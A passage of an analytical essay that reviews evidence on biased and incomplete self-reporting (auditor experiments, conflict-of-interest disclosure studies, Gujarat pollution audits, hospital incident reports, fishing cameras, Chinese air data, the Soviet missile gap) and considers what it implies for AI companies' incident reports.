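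An eight-point gap is large for a change of a few words in the instructions, especially since these auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, because the problems had no agreed answers and auditors working for an investor may be too strict. The auditors also weren't paid more for being accurate, so those working for the company may have knowingly favoured their client.

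The next experiment added a payment for accuracy. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and had them negotiate the sale of a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their clients openly and then gave the experimenters a private estimate of what E-Settle was worth. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and an agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of that. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

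The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. People who admit to some bias and say they have allowed for it may have corrected only a small part of it.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for further business. Agents on the flat fee were biased too, and the form of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. This suggests that working for one side is enough to bias people even when they have no financial stake in the result. But there were only 56 agents across two sides and three forms of pay, or about nine per group, so the experiment could easily have missed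 a real effect of pay.

In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the flat fee. Some never met their client, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and the closeness of the relationship made no significant difference. The agents could also bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

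The agents had already taken a public position, and their private estimates may instead show that they wanted to stay consistent with it more than they wanted $3. Moore and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. They also note that nobody in the experiments faced punishment for fraud. The experiments didn't test large rewards or serious penalties, so Moore and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that ending partisan ties may be the only cure.

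### Disclosing an interest

People who can't remove their own bias can still disclose their interest so that readers can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this works, using jars of coins. Participants estimated how much money was in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Participants earned more if their estimates were accurate. Some advisers also earned more for accurate estimates, but others earned more for high ones, and only some of the participants they advised knew this.

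Disclosure could make things worse in two ways. People who knew about the adviser's interest didn't discount the advice as much as they should have, and advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an adviser who thinks a jar holds $20 would say $24 if nobody knew of his interest, but might say $28 if he had to disclose it. A listener who then takes off $3 arrives at $25, which is further from the truth than the $24 she would have believed without the disclosure. Readers in the cheap-talk model correct fully for a bias they know about, but this listener takes off less than the adviser adds.

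In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel that fair warning entitles them to push harder, which psychologists call moral licensing. The researchers also found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. The comparison is more useful to a reader than a bare statement of interest because it gives some idea of how much to discount the advice.

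A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. A patient who declines a doctor's suggestion to join a drug trial normally seems cautious. If the doctor has just disclosed a payment from the drug's maker, declining may look like an accusation, so the patient may trust the advice less and still feel more pressure to follow it. This pressure matters little for someone reading a published incident report, but it could affect an outside reviewer who works beside a company's staff every day.

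Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss studies suggesting that feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce the harmful effects. Listeners who later find out what was in the jar can learn how much to discount the advice, and advisers who can be punished have a reason to exaggerate less. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

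Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has taken a drug company's money usually believes in the drug, and a patient who sees that the doctor is sincere may see no reason to discount the advice. The same objection applies to engineers who believe their company's safeguards worked. Cain helped to run the original experiments and so has a position to defend, but readers can check the objection against the designs of the studies he criticises.

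The evidence is a reason not to assume that a line such as "the company funded this review" solves the problem. It does not show that interests should stay secret, because a reader who knows about an interest can look for a second source, which the people estimating the coins couldn't do.

### Reading silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether unravelling happens among real people. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more the closer the guess was, and the first earned more the higher it was. Full unravelling would mean that only the 1s stayed hidden.

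In practice, the first players showed high numbers and hid low ones. They benefited from hiding low numbers because many second players guessed too high when they saw no number. The first players seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about how the second players would guess were accurate on average. The second players became more sceptical after repeated feedback on what the hidden numbers had been.

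Readers of real incident reports have more excuse for giving a silent company the benefit of the doubt, since they often can't tell whether it has any evidence to hide. They also get less feedback, because a hidden incident may take years to come out, or never come out at all. A company that stays silent therefore probably does better than the theory predicts, and a rule that relies on readers' suspicion to force disclosure will force less of it.

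### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies usually choose and pay their own outside auditors, so hiring one may not solve these problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years testing an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat's High Court had introduced compulsory audits in 1996 because inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the scheme's safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

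The plants still hired the auditors and looked for cheap ones. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on, and the plants went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

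The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
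- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened, but not where.
- In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

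Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Those results didn't go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay. They let the researchers compare what the auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The cluster in the auditors' reports can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to pass, or by the regulator setting the limit at a level most plants could just meet, because either would have produced the same cluster in the back-checks. Some plants were even much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure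 just under the limit than to measure. This means that many of the auditors were making numbers up rather than shading real measurements.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty, but it didn't end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

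Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so the researchers could check whether the new system had attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. These firms knew how to measure pollution accurately, and they did it much more often under the new system.

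### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their mean) lower under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

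The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than one and a half times over, it did so less than 10% of the time. An accurate report was therefore a serious risk only for the worst polluters, which were the plants that reduced their pollution.

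The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for much of that effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because these plants had records of breaking the rules and their other samples were also very dirty.

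Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the new system didn't significantly change that share. The researchers also saw signs that, under the old system, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones. Better incentives for auditors improve the reports that are filed, but they reveal little about plants that don't file.

### Which change did the work

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the improvement. It doesn't show that paying auditors from a central fund was necessary, or that it would have been enough by itself. Perhaps back-checks, with a real threat that auditors would lose work, would have produced most of the improvement even if plants had kept paying them.

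Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If auditors are checked but plants choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If auditors are assigned at random but their fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, they still have reason to invent numbers. These arguments from economic theory are sensible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

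The study contains weaker evidence about two of the parts. Auditors' pollution readings under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just as pay for accuracy began. But the lottery didn't decide that timing, so something else that changed at the start of the second year may have caused the jump. For instance, the researchers showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores to explain how the new pay would work, and the scores alone may have made some auditors more careful.

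The evidence on back-checks comes from plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. When the colleges began visiting, auditors whose clients had recently been visited started to report more accurately. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative, but it is what one would expect if auditors respond to the risk of being caught.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300 per plant, but they warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges doing the back-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

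A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict between the Gujarat result and the E-Settle experiments, in which agents stayed biased despite a payment for accuracy. An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, and someone else can repeat the measurement. Valuing a company takes judgement, and people can get it badly wrong while trying to be honest. The Gujarat auditors had also stopped working for the plants, while the E-Settle agents had just spent the session serving one side. Money and checks seem to work well against fabrication, but there is much less reason to expect them to correct honest errors of judgement.

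### Applying the results to AI companies

None of these experiments involved an AI company, and most studied individuals, whereas a company's incident report passes through engineers, managers, lawyers and press officers. Some of them may catch a colleague's bias, but they all work for the company, so they may also share it.

The lawsuit and E-Settle experiments make it likely that employees who honestly try to assess their own company's incident will judge it too kindly. So proof that OpenAI's on-call staff were sincere on June 27 would be weak evidence that they were right. But the experiments can't show how strong this bias is inside an AI company, or even that it always favours the company. Security staff can get into trouble for missing an attack, which gives them a reason to err towards alarm.

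Disclosure is more useful for interests that are hard to see, such as a consultant's hope of further work from an AI developer, than for obvious ones, such as the developer's interest in its own reputation. But the coin-jar experiments suggest that even when the consultant discloses that hope, readers will discount the consultant's findings too little.

The Gujarat results apply most directly to statements that a second team could verify from the original records, such as when an alert went off or how many agents took part in an attack. They apply much less to judgments about how serious an incident was or what an agent was trying to do, which can't be measured again. Even verifiable statements are harder to check for AI incidents. A plant goes on polluting, so a checker can take a new sample ten days later, but an AI incident is over by the time anyone checks it, and the checker has to rely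 on logs that the company itself has kept. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that accurate reports would change a company's behaviour if nobody had the power to act on them.

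## Incident reports checked against independent records

In the Gujarat experiment, engineering colleges could catch false pollution readings because they measured the same plants again. Outside an experiment, researchers can do something similar if they find a second record of the same events, one that the reporter doesn't control. They then look for events that appear in only one of the records.

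Researchers sometimes take events from an independent record and look up each one in the reporter's own files. When the independent record is new, they can instead check whether the reports changed when it began. If fishers log more turtles as soon as cameras go aboard, they were probably leaving some out before.

A gap between the records doesn't prove that anyone hid an incident. Staff may have missed the event or not thought it counted. The two records may define an incident differently, or the independent record may contain errors. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A hospital whose nurses don't recognise an infection as harm needs training and clearer definitions, but these wouldn't stop an official from deleting a bad reading.

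### Hospital reports and patients' charts

Hospitals ask staff to file a report when medical care harms a patient. The patient's chart is a second record of the same stay. The same staff write the chart, so it isn't fully independent, but they write it to guide treatment rather than to count mistakes.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared incident reports with patient charts at three large US teaching hospitals, using 795 randomly chosen patients from October 2004. Reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, which suggest that something may have gone wrong. Doctors then checked their findings. This method found 354 harmful events. Automated screening of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting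 systems contained 4.

Differing definitions explain part of this gap. The researchers counted any unintended injury from care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, preventable or not, while hospitals often design their reporting systems around unexpected events that cause death or serious injury. But definitions can't easily explain why staff had reported only 2 of the 33 events in the three most severe categories, which include death.

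The researchers had a conflict of interest too. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the trigger method and paid for part of the study, and every author had some affiliation with it. A poor result for ordinary reporting makes the institute's method look better. The charts may also be less complete than the comparison suggests. The three counts add up to 393, the total number of events, so either the researchers credited each event to a single method or no two methods found the same event. In the second case, the chart reviewers missed all four events that staff had reported.

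Other work supports the general finding, though with different numbers. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which found that voluntary reporting detects about 4% as many events as the trigger method. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, note that rates of harm vary widely between studies, so nobody should treat one team's chart review as the true count.

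The Office of Inspector General, the watchdog at the US Department of Health and Human Services, ran a larger comparison for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Its reviewers used a modified version of the trigger method on the charts of 780 patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. They found 302 harmful events, and the office asked the 195 hospitals concerned whether staff had reported each one. Hospitals answered for 293 events. Staff had reported 40 of them, or about 14%, including only 2 of the 18 that led to permanent disability or death.

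The true share may be somewhat higher. HHS OIG asked about the events two years later, and hospitals may have lost some of the paperwork or withheld it for fear of being sued.

### Why hospital staff didn't report

HHS OIG also asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff hadn't considered the event reportable, perhaps because staff noticed no error or regarded the harm as slight or as a known side effect of treatment. Another 25% were kinds of events that staff usually report, and administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them.

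The administrators who gave these answers had a stake in them. An administrator would rather tell a government inspector that a nurse didn't recognise an infection as harm than that she kept quiet to protect a surgeon. But the pattern of reporting fits their explanation. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A hospital that wanted to hide harm would have at least as much reason to hide falls, which are sudden, easy to understand and easy to blame on someone. Staff are trained to report falls, while an infection from a catheter develops slowly and can seem like a normal part of a hospital stay.

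About half the US states also ran their own systems for collecting reports from hospitals. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* found that state rules required hospitals to report an estimated 12% of all harmful events, and that hospitals reported 1%. Most of the events that hospitals were required to report weren't in their internal systems either, so the main problem was again that hospitals failed to identify them.

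HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and the remaining 16% were unclear, as Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) recounts. The 35% isn't quite comparable with the earlier 14%, because the new survey counted other surveillance systems as well as staff reports. Hospitals said they hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions.

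The 2018 data also let us examine failure to report separately from failure to notice, because hospitals had already captured 94 of the events in their own systems. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94 to an outside body, and they had reported 5 (Maxwell, 2025, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). Two of the ten unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. Confusion about the rules explains some of the omissions. One hospital didn't report an infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, although HHS OIG's reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Maxwell also counted an event as unreported when the hospital didn't know whether it had reported it. With only 15 events, the rate is very uncertain, but hospitals evidently can fail to report harm to regulators even after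 recording it themselves.

### Fishing logbooks and cameras

A fisher is unlikely to miss a drowned dolphin in a net, so fishing logbooks are better than hospital incident reports for finding cases where people knew about an event and left it out.

Fishers in Australia's federally managed fisheries have to log what they keep, what they throw back, and any contact with protected species. In July 2015 the regulator introduced cameras in several of these fisheries, including one for tuna and billfish off the east coast and one that nets sharks in the south. Analysts on shore aim to check 10% of each boat's hauls against its logbook, and the fishers get feedback. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers following the implementation of electronic monitoring* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from the first two years of cameras with those from the previous six.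 It included only boats that had fished in all eight years, 28 in the tuna fishery and 16 in the shark fishery.

| Average number logged | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks** | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Contacts with turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Contacts with seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
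| **Shark fishery, per 1,000 metres of net** | | |
| Contacts with seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Contacts with dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |

The figure for fish that boats kept serves as a control. Someone already checked it when the boats landed, so the cameras gave fishers no new reason to report it accurately, and it barely changed. The entries that rose were those that nobody could previously check without sending an observer to sea.

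Cameras may not explain the whole rise in reports. More animals may have been in the water, or some skippers may have changed how they fished, and the study had no comparison group of boats without cameras. Emery and colleagues think these changes are unlikely to explain all of it. Turtles, seabirds and dolphins breed too slowly for their numbers to grow many times over within a few years, and neither the landed catch nor the areas the boats fished changed much. Older evidence from an Australian sardine fishery also showed under-reporting. Fishers there had logged only 3.6% of the times observers saw nets surround dolphins, and 1.9% of the dolphin deaths.

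Some logbook errors are honest. Researchers in Hawaii concluded that fishers there logged too few blue sharks because they were too busy, and too many blue marlin because they mistook other fish for marlin. The Australian fishers got feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the regulator wanted.

In the shark fishery, logged discards rose only for the target species. The regulator had told these fishers that its main concern was dolphins and sea lions, and six months after the cameras arrived it said it would tolerate incomplete records of discards. The fishers seem to have become more accurate mainly about what they expected someone to check. In a pilot project in Palau, boats carried cameras, but nobody randomly audited their logbooks or sent the crews feedback. Gilman and colleagues found no significant difference between the logs of boats with cameras and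 those without. This is only a hint that cameras need auditors to have much effect, because the fisheries differ in other ways.

### Chinese air quality before and after automation

China's central government used to rely on city officials for air pollution figures, and cleaner air was one of the targets that affected those officials' promotions. Nobody validated the figures, so officials could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

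From 2012 the Chinese government connected monitoring stations to a network that sends it readings in real time and raises an alert when readings from nearby stations don't match. For *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues collected the date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 stations. Connecting a city's monitors should not change its actual pollution, so a sudden jump in the reported figures on that day suggests that the earlier ones were false.

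Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation. Greenstone and colleagues describe this as 35% because they divide it by the new average, 99.5 micrograms. By that measure, the old figures had been about a third too low.

New equipment is an unlikely cause of the jump, because the cities kept their existing instruments and methods for PM10 and bought new ones only for other pollutants. Satellite readings of haze, which city officials couldn't influence, showed no jump when the cities automated. Many cities could choose when to automate, and some may have picked a season when the air was about to get cleaner, but that would have hidden a jump. The researchers also looked separately at cities that automated on the government's deadline.

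A rule change complicates the comparison. A daily average used to need only 12 hours of readings but needs 20 under the new system. Under the old rule, stations that broke down for part of a day could have published incomplete averages without anyone cheating. But to explain such a large jump, the missing hours would have had to be unusually polluted, and leaving out polluted hours is one of the methods of manipulation the researchers suspected.

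The jump varied a lot between cities. The researchers could estimate it separately for 74 of them and found clear under-reporting in 33. In 12 of those, the jump was more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer cities with dirtier air. So it would be unfair to assume that every city official falsified data, even though they all had much the same incentive.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, had already found signs of manipulation using only the cities' own figures. China counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if pollution stayed below a set limit. About half the cities reported suspicious PM10 levels around that limit, mostly on days when the anomaly would be hardest to spot. Tests like this are useful when no second record exists, but they detect manipulation only near the threshold, so a city that lowered all its readings by the same proportion might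 well pass.

The false figures probably affected people outside government. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, although some of the increase may have happened because the government was also publicising air pollution at the time.

### Late reports from medical device makers

When a manufacturer learns that one of its medical devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. In a *BMJ* study of more than four million of these reports, Everhart and colleagues (2025) compared the date the manufacturer was notified of each event with the date the FDA received the report. About 71% arrived on time and 9% took more than six months. Roughly another 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody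 could tell whether they were late.

A late report can't result from a failure to notice the event, because the deadline is counted from the day the manufacturer learns of it. But the second record is weaker here than in the other comparisons. The FDA controls the date of receipt, while the manufacturer supplies the date it learned of the event, so a company can make a late report look punctual by entering a later date. The study also can't show how many events companies never report, because it covers only the reports they file.

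A few manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the total is a poor guide to the typical company. Companies can have decent reasons for delay, for example when the seriousness of an injury becomes clear only after further investigation. A company that reviews old complaints and finds some it should have reported will also send the FDA a large batch of late reports, which makes its lateness figures worse even though it has started to follow the rules.

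### Drug and device trials by sponsor

Medical researchers have often compared trials paid for by manufacturers with trials with other sponsors. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 such comparisons. Trials sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to have a favourable overall conclusion.

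This comparison is looser than checking a logbook against a camera, because the two groups of trials are different events. Companies may pick promising treatments to test, as they may have done with the cancer drugs in Goldman's example. They may also choose a weak competitor to test against, which makes the result favourable before anyone reports it. On most of the standard checks for bias, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, company trials did about as well as others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Those checks would therefore not have shown a reader what was causing the difference in results.

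One comparison in the review comes closer to testing the reporting itself. A paper's conclusions agreed with its results less often when a company had paid for the trial. Companies' choice of promising drugs can't easily explain this, since it would improve the results along with the conclusions. The gap suggests that some authors described mixed results too favorably, which a reader can catch by checking the conclusions against the paper's own results. To find results that a company never published, researchers would need a record outside the journals, such as the data the company gave to a regulator.

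### Companies that report their own violations

The comparisons so far measure what reporters leave out. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) asked instead what to conclude about a company that does report its own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, and Toffel and Short examined what happened afterwards at facilities that had used this scheme.

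Regulators treated a voluntary disclosure as a good sign and moved inspections away from companies that made one, even though a company might confess to a trivial breach to keep inspectors away from a serious one. Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better with the rules and improve their environmental performance, and concluded that the lighter treatment was justified.

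The companies had volunteered, so the study can't fully separate the effect of disclosing from the kind of company that discloses. Managers who were already planning to clean up may have been most willing to confess. The distinction may not matter much to an outsider deciding which companies to worry about, because a voluntary report would be a good sign either way. It matters more to a regulator considering compulsory disclosure, since forcing a reluctant company to report won't necessarily make it careful.

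### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports that an organisation files depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of noticed incidents reported

A rise in reports could come from better reporting rather than more harm. In the 2012 hospital study, staff reported 14% of harmful events, and HHS OIG calculated that the share would have been 38% if they had also reported the missed cases of kinds they usually report. A hospital that started reporting those cases and changed nothing else would file 2.7 times as many reports for the same number of harmful events. Ten of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said that data from their systems could be hard to interpret, for instance because a rise in one type of report might mean either more events or better reporting.

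The number of reports can rise while safety improves. Suppose a company has 200 incidents in one year and reports 10% of them. The next year it has 100 incidents and reports 40%. Its reports double from 20 to 40, although its incidents have halved. More worryingly, reports can also fall while incidents increase, as may happen if a company cuts its monitoring budget.

The Australian logbooks show how to tell better reporting from a real increase. If there had been more fish and animals in the water, the catch that boats kept should probably have gone up too. Instead, the increase appeared in what only the cameras could check, and it began when the cameras arrived. The same test should work elsewhere, with a count of events that are very hard to hide, such as deaths or outages that customers notice, as the control. If that count stays level while reports of minor events rise, people are probably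 reporting more of what happens, but if both rise, the danger may really be growing.

Comparisons between organisations are harder, because there is often no date on which anything changed. An AI developer that publishes six incidents may be more careless than a rival that publishes one, or it may just search harder for them. Knowing how many incidents outsiders discovered first would help to distinguish these explanations, as it did with the attack on Hugging Face, though outsiders only find incidents that reach them.

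Regulators also need to be careful how they use reported numbers. According to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*, the rise in logged contacts with protected species enabled the fisheries regulator to review and change its rules for protecting them. If it had fined boats for each turtle they logged, fishers would have had a reason to leave them out again. The groundfish fishery in British Columbia penalises inaccurate reporting instead. If a boat reports its discards inaccurately, the regulator can require a review of all its camera footage or make it carry an observer at its own expense.

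## Threat claims from parties that gain from alarm or reassurance

Fishing logbooks and air monitors record past events, so a second record can show what somebody left out. Threat reports are harder to check, because the danger may be in the future or in a place that outsiders can't inspect. American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 are a rare exception. Several agencies with different interests estimated the same hidden danger, and within a few years everyone could see how far off each had been.

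### Counting Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, a few weeks later. Critics of the American government began to warn of a "missile gap". The CIA and the intelligence branches of the armed services wrote joint papers, called National Intelligence Estimates, on how many missiles the Soviets could fire. An agency that disagreed with the joint figure could add its own in a footnote.

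US agencies had different interests in the estimates of Soviet forces. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), the interviewer suggested to Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates for the CIA, that a large Soviet force would help the Air Force argue for more missiles of its own. The interviewer added that the Army didn't want money spent on such programmes, and that the CIA had no interest either way and its estimates fell in the middle.

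*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of the dispute by Parkinson and Potter, compares the estimates with the number of launchers that analysts later established. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 and differed over where in that range the number would fall, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. By August they had split into camps, which the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* describes. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give each camp's August figure for mid-1961.

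| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launchers in mid-1961 (actual number: 4)** | | | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | joint figure |
| **Launchers in mid-1963 (actual number: 91)** | | | |
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | joint figure |
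| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | joint figure |

The Air Force's estimate was the highest in nearly every row, as its interest would suggest. But the CIA, which had no missiles to pay for, was also badly wrong. In August 1960, its estimate of launchers for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. The Air Force's was 50 times too high, and the Army and Navy's about 12 times. A reader who averaged the three figures to cancel out the agencies' interests would have expected 133 launchers, but there were four.

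Opposed interests can't cancel a mistake that everyone shares. In their projections, American analysts assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely, because the Soviets kept testing it. The missile was too cumbersome, so the Soviets built only a few launchers for it while they developed a better one. The analysts had also listened to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev gained if the West feared him, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger he posed. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was exaggerating it.

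Stoertz believed that most of the officers were sincere, and he didn't think the services had distorted their figures on purpose. He thought someone from the Air Force's bomber command would naturally expect a rival power to want a big long-range force. When the Soviets paused their missile tests, the Air Force concluded that they were getting ready to deploy, while the CIA saw a slow-moving programme. The Army and Navy thought that if nobody could find launch sites, there probably weren't any.

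Parkinson and Potter are less generous, writing that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests. The figures fit either explanation. Both accounts also come from the CIA's side, and the CIA had its own reputation to protect. The CIA's 1968 draft paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* concluded that the estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but hadn't caused it.

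Some of the claims could be checked at the time. In early 1960 the Air Force briefed the other agencies on its high figures but didn't give the joint missile committee the data behind them until the committee asked. A working group then assessed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, a test range the agencies already knew about. Thomas Lanphier, who represented the maker of the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that there had been Soviet missile tests the director hadn't heard about. According to Stoertz, the CIA investigated carefully and found no such tests.

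Critics also accused the administration of understating the threat. When the estimates came down, Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, suggested that officials had manipulated the intelligence to balance the budget. The administration did stand to gain from lower estimates, which would justify its level of defence spending. But even the lower estimates were far too high.

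The dispute lasted as long as nobody could tell whether the Soviets had hidden their launch sites or hadn't built them. American spy planes had photographed too little of the country to settle it. Satellites returned their first usable film in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Many of the suspected areas were empty, and the joint estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again. Stoertz recalled that its intelligence staff were still arguing long afterwards that a launch site could look like anything, so the Soviets might have hidden hundreds, a claim that no photograph could have disproved.

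In the 1960s, the estimates tended to understate future Soviet forces instead, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. Anyone who had responded to the missile gap by discounting every warning by the same fraction would have been wrong again within a few years.

### The attacks that security firms leave out

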